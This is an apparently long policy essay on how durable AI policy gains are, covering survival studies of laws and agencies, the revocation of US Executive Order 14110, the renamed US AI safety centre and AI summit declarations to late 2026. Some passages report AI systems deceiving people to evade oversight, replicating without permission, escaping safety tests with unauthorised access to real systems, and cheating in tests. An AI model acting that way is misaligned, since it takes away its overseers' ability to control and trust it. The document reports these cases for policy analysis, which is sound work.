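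Ragusa used this reasoning to predict that two of Joe Biden's laws would probably survive the Congress elected in 2024: the CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories, and the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidises clean energy. Many Republicans represented districts that received the money. In July 2025 Congress increased the tax credit for chip factories but cut short many of the clean energy credits. The forecast was right in that neither law was repealed outright, but a solar company could still lose credits it had planned around.

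*After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, tracked individual programmes rather than whole statutes, covering every federal domestic programme that began between 1971 and 2003. A programme was more likely to end the more the party make-up of Congress differed from that of the Congress that created it. Programmes need money every year, so opponents can end one without changing the law that authorised it. Supporters of a new AI safety body therefore have to keep securing its funding long after it is created.

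### Government agencies

Two well-known counts of American agencies seem to contradict each other. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman compared the federal agencies that existed in 1923 with those of 1973 and found that only 27 of the 1923 group, about 15 per cent, had disappeared. David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) followed agencies created after 1946. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* reports that 251 of 426 such agencies, or 59 per cent, had ceased to exist by 1997, though Lewis's abstract gives 62 per cent. The agencies that ended included the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on science and technology.

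Much of the difference comes from which agencies each study counted. Kaufman's agencies had already survived long enough to be operating in 1923, and because he compared only 1923 and 1973, he would have missed an agency created in 1930 and closed in 1950. Lewis counted such short-lived agencies. Kaufman's figure is therefore better for estimating an established agency's chances of survival, and Lewis's is better for estimating a new agency's.

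Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, estimated how an agency's risk of termination changes with age, again for 1946 to 1997. Over an agency's first fifty years, the risk was highest at about five years. In their theory, politicians learn about a new agency from rare events such as conspicuous failures, so they take some time to decide that it isn't worth keeping. Agencies were less likely to be terminated under divided government and, more surprisingly, when the deficit was high.

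The peak at five years contradicts the model's assumption of a constant hazard rate. It also differs from the simplest version of policy feedback, in which a measure is weakest on the day it starts. A new agency seems to face less risk for a short period at first than it does around its fifth year.

### International organisations

Governments sometimes abandon an international organisation without closing it. Julia Gray, in *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), sorted international economic organisations by whether they were still active. About 52 per cent were alive, 10 per cent were dead, and the remaining 38 per cent were "zombies", which kept up some appearance of operating but made no progress towards their goals. Organisations did better when they could attract capable staff and when their staff had some independence from member governments.

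Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted formal endings over a much longer period and found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 had ended by 2015. Outside shocks such as wars were a leading cause, and organisations were more likely to end if they were new, had few members or lacked a central structure. Gray's figures suggest that such a count misses most failures, at least among economic organisations, where zombies outnumbered dead organisations by nearly four to one.

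### The figures by instrument

The percentages below are not a ranking, because the periods of observation run from a few years to a century.

| Instrument | Cases followed | Outcome | What counts as survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| State policy, narrowly approved by voters | Close referendums since 1900 | Just under 80% after 100 years | Policy or a version of it is operative |
| State policy, narrowly rejected by voters | Close referendums since 1900 | Just under 40% after 100 years | Policy or a version of it is operative |
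| Executive order (Lowande and Poznansky) | Orders of 1937–2021 | About 74% never revoked; about 89% survive the next term | No formal revocation |
| Executive order (*Between Two Fires*) | Orders of 1949–2013 | 50% | No revocation, amendment or supersession |
| Landmark federal law (LegBranch) | Laws of 1951–2006 | Risk highest about ten years after passage | No provision repealed |
| Established federal agency (Kaufman) | Agencies existing in 1923 | About 85% in 1973 | Agency still exists |
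| New federal agency (Lewis) | Agencies created 1946–97 | About 41% in 1997 | Agency still exists |
| International economic organisation (Gray) | Active and inactive bodies | 52% alive, 38% inactive, 10% dead | Progress towards the body's goals |
| Intergovernmental organisation (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni) | Bodies created 1815–2015 | Under two-thirds in 2015 | No formal ending |

New agencies were much less durable than executive orders, even though closing an agency usually takes more than a signature. Ranking policy gains only by how hard they are to revoke can therefore be misleading. An order can remain unrevoked for decades because nobody has a reason to remove it, whereas an agency has to keep justifying its annual cost.

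### Two treaties

The averages can't show why one agreement grows stronger while another collapses. The Montreal Protocol and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty are useful to compare because both dealt with a dangerous technology, had strong support in the US Senate, and allowed a party to leave.

The **Montreal Protocol** of 1987 controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its modest first version required industrial countries to halve their use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), found in refrigerators and aerosol cans, by the end of the century, and to freeze their use of three fire-extinguishing chemicals called halons. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. They later added other chemicals. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 covers hydrofluorocarbons, which manufacturers had adopted as substitutes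 for CFCs and which turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Every member state of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

The **ABM Treaty** of 1972 limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's long-range missiles. Its supporters feared that a country with good defences might feel safe enough to strike first, and that each side would respond to the other's defences by building more missiles. The treaty allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. In December 2001 George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice, and the United States left in June 2002. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued, but a federal court dismissed the case without deciding whether Bush had needed Congress's consent.

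The exit clauses don't explain the difference. The Montreal Protocol is, if anything, easier to leave. After four years under its controls, a party can withdraw on a year's notice without giving a reason, whereas a party leaving the ABM Treaty had to declare that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

The procedures for changing the two agreements differed much more. If parties to the Montreal Protocol fail to reach consensus, they can vote to tighten the limits on a chemical it already covers, and the new limits bind every party without further ratification. Expert panels review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years, which gives the parties a regular reason to reconsider the limits. Changing the ABM Treaty required the agreement of both governments and, in practice, the US Senate. In 1997 American and Russian negotiators agreed on which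 defences against shorter-range missiles the treaty permitted, but Clinton never submitted the agreement to the Senate, where many Republicans wanted to end the treaty.

Changes in technology also strengthened the Montreal Protocol and weakened the ABM Treaty. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986 and later sold substitutes, so tighter limits could increase its sales. The protocol restricted trade with countries that had not joined, which made staying out expensive, and from 1990 a fund helped developing countries pay to comply. The ABM Treaty banned nationwide missile defences, which many American officials and defence companies increasingly wanted to build. North Korea's test of a long-range rocket in 1998 strengthened their case, and in 1999 Congress made it national policy to deploy a missile defence as soon as the technology allowed.

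Finally, the Montreal Protocol could continue after losing a member, but the ABM Treaty had only two parties, and one of them, the Soviet Union, ceased to exist in 1991. Bush argued that the treaty belonged to the Cold War, which had ended.

Two cases can't establish how much each of these differences mattered, and the ozone problem was probably easier because few companies made the chemicals and substitutes were within reach. The labels "durable" and "reversed" also oversimplify both cases. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years, which would be a very long time for any current AI policy.

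### How far the findings carry over to AI

Spread over four years, the 11 per cent risk of revocation in the next presidential term gives the average executive order a hazard rate of about 3 per cent a year. In the model, a policy with that rate is worth 4.64 over five years, more than the 3.93 of a technique that developers use from the first day. None of these studies measures how long techniques last, so the comparison proves nothing about technical work. But it weakens the first premise of the argument for preferring technical work, because governments leave most policy gains in place even though they can revoke them.

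AI measures may not behave like the average, though, and it is hard to tell because most are less than four years old. If they follow the American pattern, an agency founded in late 2023 will face its greatest risk around 2028, and a law passed in 2024 around 2034. Their survival so far is weak evidence of how long they will last. Even if ten AI measures had each lasted three years with no losses, that record would be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a hazard rate of 10 per cent a year. The evidence would be weaker still if all ten depended on the same government.

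The findings on public attention give more reason for caution. State policies lasted because people stopped thinking about them, but AI has become more prominent since 2023. Freitas-Groff found that attention had a fairly small effect, but the sample contained no policy on a technology that was changing as fast or attracting as much investment as AI. Some AI measures are obscure, though, and a reporting duty or a technical standard might outlast a famous executive order because few people outside the industry have heard of it.

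Much of AI policy also takes forms that these studies do not cover, such as companies' voluntary pledges. Freitas-Groff guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that corporate policies are less durable than public ones. AI safety institutes are more like the new agencies Lewis studied than like state referendums, so their supporters should probably expect some to close and others to keep their names while doing less.

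Freitas-Groff suggested that policies last so long that technological change may make them obsolete before they are repealed, and gave the example of a rule against a catastrophic risk that people had since dealt with in another way. A rule can also stay in force while the risk it was written for changes.

Technical work may also help a rule last. In the model's example, a company had less reason to lobby for repeal once compliance became cheap. CFC substitutes seem to have helped the Montreal Protocol last in the same way.

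## The revoked US executive order, provision by provision

Executive Order 14110 gave instructions to many agencies, though a survival study would count the order as one failure. By January 2025 some agencies had finished their tasks, others had only reached a draft, and a few were running programmes with support in both parties. The revocation affected each of these differently.

### What the order required

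The official text, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), fills 36 pages of the Federal Register. Most of its instructions required federal agencies to write guidance, run pilot projects or report on risks by fixed deadlines. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), the order's entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, classifies it as applying mainly to government rather than the private sector.

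The most important exception was a duty on companies to report. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the President powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to use the Act, within 90 days, to require reports from any company developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model". That meant a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software weaknesses on a large scale, and evading human control through deception.

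A company had to describe its current and planned training runs and the security around them. It had to state who held the finished model's weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and how it protected them from theft. It also had to report the results of its red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities.

A model's capabilities are hard to predict before it is trained, so the order relied on a *compute threshold*, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. No publicly known model had used that much in October 2023. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The order also required owners to report any computing cluster that could in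 theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the 10^26 threshold in about twelve days, though real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum.

Companies only had to report. The order gave the government no power to stop them from training or releasing a model.

A second provision directed the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their computers to train a large model with potential for cyberattacks. The regulations were also to require the companies to make sure that foreign resellers checked their customers' identities.

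The remaining provisions that matter here fell to the government itself:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards body within the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidance on red-team testing, start work on ways to measure dangerous capabilities, and adapt its existing AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI.
- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, had to tell agencies how to use AI in their own work. It did so in two memos in 2024, M-24-10 on use and M-24-18 on purchasing.
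- The National Science Foundation, which funds academic research, had to launch a pilot version of a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers outside the big companies access to computing power, data and models.

### The revocation and the review

On the day he took office, Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled a long list of Biden's directives. A note in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* lists the AI order as item (ggg), the fifty-ninth by lettering.

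The repeal cancelled the order's instructions but not the work agencies had already done under them. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, the repeal did not address those actions. For example, a guideline that NIST published in 2024 was still NIST guidance on 21 January 2025.

Three days after the revocation, Trump issued Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), which dealt with the agencies' work under the Biden order. Section 5 required three White House advisers to immediately review every policy, regulation or other action that agencies had taken under that order, and to identify any that were inconsistent with a new national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Agency heads would then suspend, revise or rescind those items, as far as the law allowed. Where that would take time, they had to grant whatever exemptions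 the existing rules permitted. The only items the section specifically required to be revised were the two OMB memos, and it gave OMB 60 days to revise them. A separate section called for an AI action plan within 180 days.

The review therefore worked case by case, and an agency's product could survive if nobody in the new administration objected to it. The two presidents' orders even share a definition of artificial intelligence, because both take it from the National AI Initiative Act, which Congress passed in January 2021.

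A few days into the new term, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that supported much of the Biden order, published *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next*. ARI sorted the order's results into finished projects, guidelines, continuing programmes and regulations, and thought that only the finished projects were fairly safe. It also judged the immediate impact of the repeal to be limited. The second judgement has held up better, because several guidelines and programmes survived.

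### The duties on companies

The order's reporting duty ended. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report, but making this a regular duty with settled terms required a regulation. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed one in September 2024, more than ten months after Biden signed the order, and the Biden administration left office without publishing a final version.

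Trump's first-day freeze on new regulations then stopped the proposal. The freeze applied to all agencies and subjects, so it did not reflect a considered decision about AI reporting. But ARI reported that some Republicans in Congress already thought the proposal misused the Defense Production Act, which they did not think Congress had written for this purpose. ARI did not expect the rule to survive in its existing form.

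The cloud rule also stopped at the proposal stage, although Commerce had proposed it earlier, in January 2024, and had a full year to finish it. The rule was partly Republican in origin, since this section of the Biden order built on Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term.

These were the provisions that would have placed continuing duties on AI companies, and neither proposed rule took effect. Their loss deprived the government of information about training runs that had not yet produced a model, including runs at companies that would rather not share their plans. It is uncertain how much this information would have improved safety, because officials would still have needed some other power to act on a worrying report.

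### The rules for agencies

OMB issued its replacement memos on 3 April 2025, ten days after the 60-day deadline. The law firm Hunton's summary, *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, lists them as M-25-21 on use and M-25-22 on purchasing. M-25-21 "rescinds and replaces" M-24-10, though some online guides still describe the 2024 memos as binding.

The memos changed less in substance than in title. Brookings found the new guidance on AI use similar to the guidance it replaced. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* noted that agencies still had to keep inventories of their AI systems and maintain AI governance boards. The 2024 memo required extra precautions for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. The 2025 memo dropped that framing, as ARI had expected, but created a single category of "high-impact" AI that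 also requires precautions.

It also gave agencies more freedom. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, described the new approach as more flexible and driven by the agencies themselves. A safeguard is weaker if the agency it restrains can decide when it applies. The memos are therefore a partial loss, and a modest one for anyone mainly worried about advanced AI, because they govern how a benefits office or a border agency uses software, not how companies build it.

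### Research computing and finished documents

The computing pilot grew after the repeal of Biden's order, its founding document. Before that order, the 2021 statute had set up a task force to study whether a national resource was feasible. The National Science Foundation launched the pilot in 2024 and planned to run it until January 2026. ARI feared that the pilot might stop taking new projects after the repeal.

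Instead, Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended building on the pilot. The foundation then announced an operations centre to expand it, according to the House Science Committee's hearing briefing, *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026). Kelley's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026) reported the centre's launch in September 2026. That June, the House Science Committee had voted 29–0 for a bill that would write the resource into law. The bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, worried that otherwise only large companies could afford advanced research.

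The pilot also complicates the choice between policy and technical work. According to ARI, one of its purposes was to supply computing power for research on AI safety and security. Any technical results from the pilot will have depended on a policy gain.

The revocation had the least effect on work that agencies had already finished. NIST had published the Generative AI Profile, a companion to its risk framework, and the Energy Department had built AI tools to speed up permitting. Like a safety paper from 2023, these remain on record whether or not any company still uses them.

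The parent framework had firmer legal backing because Congress had told NIST to write it, but the Action Plan still encouraged NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The framework still appears on NIST's AI topic page, which dates from 2017. The page was retitled *Super intelligence* after a September 2026 executive order told agencies to use that term for AI.

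Unfinished guidance had a more mixed history. In 2024 NIST published a draft of 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The software industry's trade association commented on it in SIIA's *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), and a second draft followed in January 2025, just before Trump took office. The series continued under the new administration. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on 800-2 until March 2026, and 800-3 and 800-4 deal with the statistics of model testing and with checks on systems after release. The subject moved from how developers should manage the risk of misuse to how to measure a model. Both kinds of guidance are useful, but only the guidance on misuse risk covers what a company should do about a dangerous result.

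One of the order's biological provisions returned in a similar way. Biden had told agencies that fund life-science research to make their grantees buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. The Action Plan recommended requiring federally funded institutions to use suppliers with robust screening and customer checks.

### The US AI Safety Institute

Commerce set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST under authority the department already had, as ARI pointed out, although people often assume that the order created it. The Biden administration announced the institute a day after releasing the order, and the institute took on much of the testing and standards work that the order had assigned to NIST. The revocation therefore removed much of the reason for the institute's work without affecting its legal existence. That gave the institute little protection,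 because a new Commerce Secretary could have closed it without asking Congress.

Under its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, the institute drafted the misuse guidelines and worked with its British counterpart to test models before their release. ARI and an industry group led a coalition of more than 45 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir, that asked Congress to establish the institute in law. Legislators from both parties sponsored bills to do so.

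In February 2025 Kelly left the institute, and news organisations reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss as many as 500 recently hired employees, with the institute among the units likely to be most affected. The institute survived, and in June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, restructured and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ARI had predicted in January that the administration would keep the body and at least change its name to stress innovation and American leadership.

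Lutnick made the centre industry's main point of contact in government for AI testing. It was to reach voluntary agreements with developers, test models for national security risks, compare American systems with those of adversaries, and help the United States dominate international standards. A March presentation from NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus, the first being the adoption of AI throughout the American economy. None of the five was devoted to safety in the older sense, although two concerned the secure deployment of American AI and its protection from adversaries.

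Testing continued nonetheless. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, covering tests both before and after release. It reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on advanced unreleased models. Developers often gave CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could see what the models were capable of, including things they would normally refuse to do. Specialists from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed for work in classified settings. This is close to what the Biden order was meant to establish, except that companies take part voluntarily.

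The centre had much more trouble keeping a director. It hired one in April 2026 and dismissed that person within days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would fill in. Raman was still doing both jobs in November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report that called the centre "tiny" and mentioned further departures.

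The centre is also short of money. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to write the centre into law under yet another name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte, who sponsored this bill too, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also proposed, then withdrew, lifting the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. Even if the bill became law, Congress would still have to approve the centre's funding each year.

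The centre took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the autumn of 2026. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the President's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press found in November that staff were already reporting to the White House informally. Critics feared that officials might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry, while others thought that being near the President could bring the centre more influence and perhaps a bigger budget.

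The centre has continued to publish some research, although the same Associated Press report stated that it had stopped and that Congress had begun asking why in August. NIST's list of the centre's output includes an assessment of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in mid-August. It also includes guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do, open for comment until February 2027. The guidance and the draft both carry the centre's newest name, so they date from the autumn. The centre has published less about American models. Most of the named systems in its public assessments since 2025 are Chinese, from DeepSeek and Z.ai, while most of its findings on unreleased American models remain private.

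The centre's present mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is mostly Lutnick's 2025 list with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These include two of the three dangers in the Biden order's definition of a dual-use model, but not the third, a model that evades human control. However, "such as" leaves room for it, the Action Plan recommended research on keeping AI under control, and the centre has published work on AI agents that cheat in tests. The centre must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, a job few people would associate with a safety institute.

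### What ended and what continued

| Provision or body | What happened to it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on models above the compute threshold | Rule proposed September 2024, frozen January 2025 | Ended |
| Reports on foreign customers training models in the cloud | Rule proposed January 2024, frozen January 2025 | Ended |
| Agencies' use of AI (M-24-10) | M-25-21 took its place in April 2025, with similar duties and more discretion | Replaced |
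| Agencies' purchases of AI (M-24-18) | M-25-22 took its place in April 2025 | Replaced |
| Research computing pilot | Gained an operations centre in 2026 | Continued |
| NIST's testing guidance | New drafts in the same series, more about measurement | Continued |
| Generative AI Profile and other finished work | Complete before the revocation | Continued, on record |
| US AI Safety Institute (not created by the order) | CAISI from June 2025, CAISSI from autumn 2026 | Renamed, with a changed mandate |

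The revocation ended only two of the eight provisions outright, but the eight were not equally important. For someone concerned about the most capable models, the reporting duty was probably the most valuable part of the order, because it would have applied to every developer above the threshold, cooperative or not. The testing centre survives, but it sees only the models that companies choose to show it. Although careful companies will probably show it a lot, careless ones can decline.

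However, the duty that ended had existed for only a little over a year and had never become a final rule. The revocation mostly ended what the order might have gone on to do. I roughly estimate that the government kept well over half of what the order had achieved by January 2025 and lost most of what the order had promised to require of companies.

### Why some parts survived

The order's weak legal form explains how quickly it was revoked, but not which parts survived. The computing pilot existed because of the order and had no statute of its own, yet it expanded. The safety institute rested only on a departmental decision, yet a Commerce Secretary from the other party kept it.

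Lack of time explains more, at least for the two rules. Had Commerce finished them, the new administration would have had to repeal them through the slower procedure for regulations. But they would have had to be finished early, because the Congressional Review Act lets a new Congress cancel rules from the final months of the previous one by simple majorities, with the President's signature. In 2025 that power reached back to about August 2024, and Commerce did not propose its reporting rule until September. To avoid the risk of cancellation by Congress, it would have had to write the rule, collect comments and publish a final text within about nine months of Biden signing the order. A determined administration could still have removed a final rule, as the quick end of the AI diffusion rules showed. Lack of time also does not explain the loss of M-24-10, which had been in force for a year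 when OMB replaced it.

Partisan ownership fits the pattern best, provided it means disagreement over particular policies rather than hostility to everything Biden did. The new administration removed the word "safety" from the institute's name, dropped the language of rights from the agency memos and wanted references to diversity removed from the risk framework. It kept the testing for weapons and cyber risks, which it saw as matters of national security, and the provision of computing for researchers, which Republicans in Congress had long supported. The surviving programmes also had industry support, whereas the reporting duty had critics in Congress and gave companies paperwork with little benefit. The cloud rule fits less well, since it continued a policy from Trump's first term and still stalled. However, it was stopped by a general freeze, which didn't require anyone to judge the rule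 itself.

These explanations work together. As an executive order and not a law, the policy left a new president free to choose which parts to keep. The companies' duties had no protection because the reporting rule was not finished in time. The president's choices followed the administration's views and the interests of the programmes' users. If this is right, the order's supporters could have saved more of it by finishing the reporting rule in the first half of 2024, but a law would have helped only if some Republicans had wanted it too.

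## AI summits, safety institutes and company pledges since 2023

Donald Trump formally revoked Executive Order 14110, but governments rarely end international commitments on AI so openly. Nobody has revoked the declaration from the first AI summit in 2023, and one more country has joined it since. However, its supporters have endorsed weaker texts at later summits.

### How four summits described the danger

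Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), governments warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They feared misuse, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, but also "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that don't do what people want. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop national policies to address them. The declaration was not binding. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, supported it, and New Zealand joined in October 2024.

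On the summit's second day, a smaller group that did not include China discussed testing. *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023) names ten countries, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They all recognised the importance of governments and developers working together.

At the next meeting, the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, governments treated innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety, which looks like a first step away from Bletchley. Yet *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024) appeared with a ministers' statement that was more precise about the dangers than the Bletchley text. The ministers wrote that a model could pose "severe risks" if it could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people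 or replicating without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union supported the ministers' statement, but China did not.

France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. Signatories of the resulting *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* praised the work at Bletchley and Seoul, "noted" the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on transparency and the integrity of information. They gave more attention to access, competition and energy use, and proposed no thresholds. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that 58 countries had signed, including China, France and India.

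The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit statement, for different stated reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and warned against excessive regulation. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. Counting both refusals as opposition to AI safety would therefore be a mistake, although Britain may also have wanted to avoid disagreeing with Washington.

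India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit's declaration (Ministry of External Affairs, India, 2026) covers seven themes, including skills, scientific research and energy efficiency. Its passage on "Secure and Trusted AI" mentions a need to understand "potential security aspects" and recognises "industry-led voluntary measures". The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk", "harm" or "safety".

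Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the summit text, and Fortune (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". Daily Sabah put initial support for the text at 86 countries and two international organisations. The final list has 90 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, as well as the European Union and a United Nations agricultural fund.

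| Summit | Main stated goals | Treatment of the gravest risks | Support | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Understand the risks of advanced AI and develop policies to match | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", including from loss of control | 28 countries and the EU | None of the largest AI powers |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | "Severe risks" from help with weapons and from evading oversight, with thresholds to follow | 27 countries and the EU | China |
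| Paris, February 2025 | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI | Earlier safety commitments "noted" | 58 countries, by the first count | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Sharing the benefits of AI widely | "Potential security aspects" | 90 countries and two organisations | None of the largest AI powers |

The biggest change came after the Seoul summit, when governments stopped naming the AI abilities they feared and abandoned the plan to set thresholds. By the New Delhi summit, they had also stopped saying that developers of the most powerful systems have a particular responsibility for safety.

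The later summit texts may be weaker partly because they needed agreement from many more governments. Each additional government is a veto player in Tsebelis's sense and narrows the range of acceptable wording. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States and China both accepted the much stronger language of the Bletchley Declaration. The hosts' priorities and the American government had also changed since then.

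It is harder to show that the softer wording made anyone less safe, because a warning about catastrophe does not oblige a government to act. The most serious practical loss was probably the plan for thresholds, since agreed thresholds would have given governments a standard for judging particular models. Ministers never revoked the plan, but they missed the deadline they had set themselves, and the next declaration dealt with other subjects.

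### The Paris Call of November 2026

Stronger language returned outside the summit series on 22 September 2026, when leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, issued a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". They claimed that capable AI systems had recently escaped safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They wanted mandatory testing before release, with qualified outside experts assessing the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). They also asked members of the United Nations to consider a new international body that would set standards and verify compliance. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India.

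Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also listed ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and remained open to others. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omitted the Japanese developer Sakana AI, leaving nine companies.

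The signatories named the dangers that were no longer mentioned at New Delhi. They agreed to work on a common framework for evaluating advanced models, particularly for cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "loss of control". Developers promised to disclose their models' known risks and to maintain ways of shutting models down, even during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for employees who report serious risks. The Bletchley Declaration contained nothing as specific about shutdown or whistleblowers.

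But many of the promises are qualified. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments and companies will explore whether a mechanism for sharing incident reports "would help". The declaration sets no deadlines and no common limits on acceptable risk, so it will be difficult to tell when a signatory has broken its word. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

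The Paris Call therefore reverses the trend in wording but not in support. Issued 21 months after the Paris summit, it is the first declaration since then with major AI companies behind it to treat loss of control as a serious danger again. But nine governments back it, compared with 28 and the European Union for the Bletchley declaration, and the nine do not include the two countries where companies build most of the leading models.

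Comparing the Paris Call with the September call also shows how much the terms can affect support. France, Japan and Britain had not joined the September call for mandatory testing when the Dutch government published it, but all three signed the Paris Call, which included the qualifier "where appropriate". They may have had other reasons. Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, for example, hoped to broker a global agreement during his country's coming G20 presidency. No text so far has combined firm duties with the support of the governments best placed to enforce them.

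### What continued between the summits

Governments have to agree on each summit declaration afresh, so if they do nothing, there is no new one. An institute or a regular scientific report has staff, a budget and a next task, so someone usually has to act to stop it. This may be why the less visible work of the summit series held up better than the declarations.

The **International AI Safety Report** began with the Bletchley governments' decision to build a shared understanding of the evidence. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads an international group of experts who summarise research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work, but do not recommend particular policies. At Seoul, ministers welcomed an interim version and agreed to work on future reports. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.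 That month's New Delhi Declaration does not mention the report.

The report combines features of policy and technical work. Governments commissioned it, and new editions depend on their cooperation, but its contents are research findings. If every government withdrew, the existing editions would remain on record. Readers would lose the updates, which matter a great deal because evidence about the leading models can be out of date within a year.

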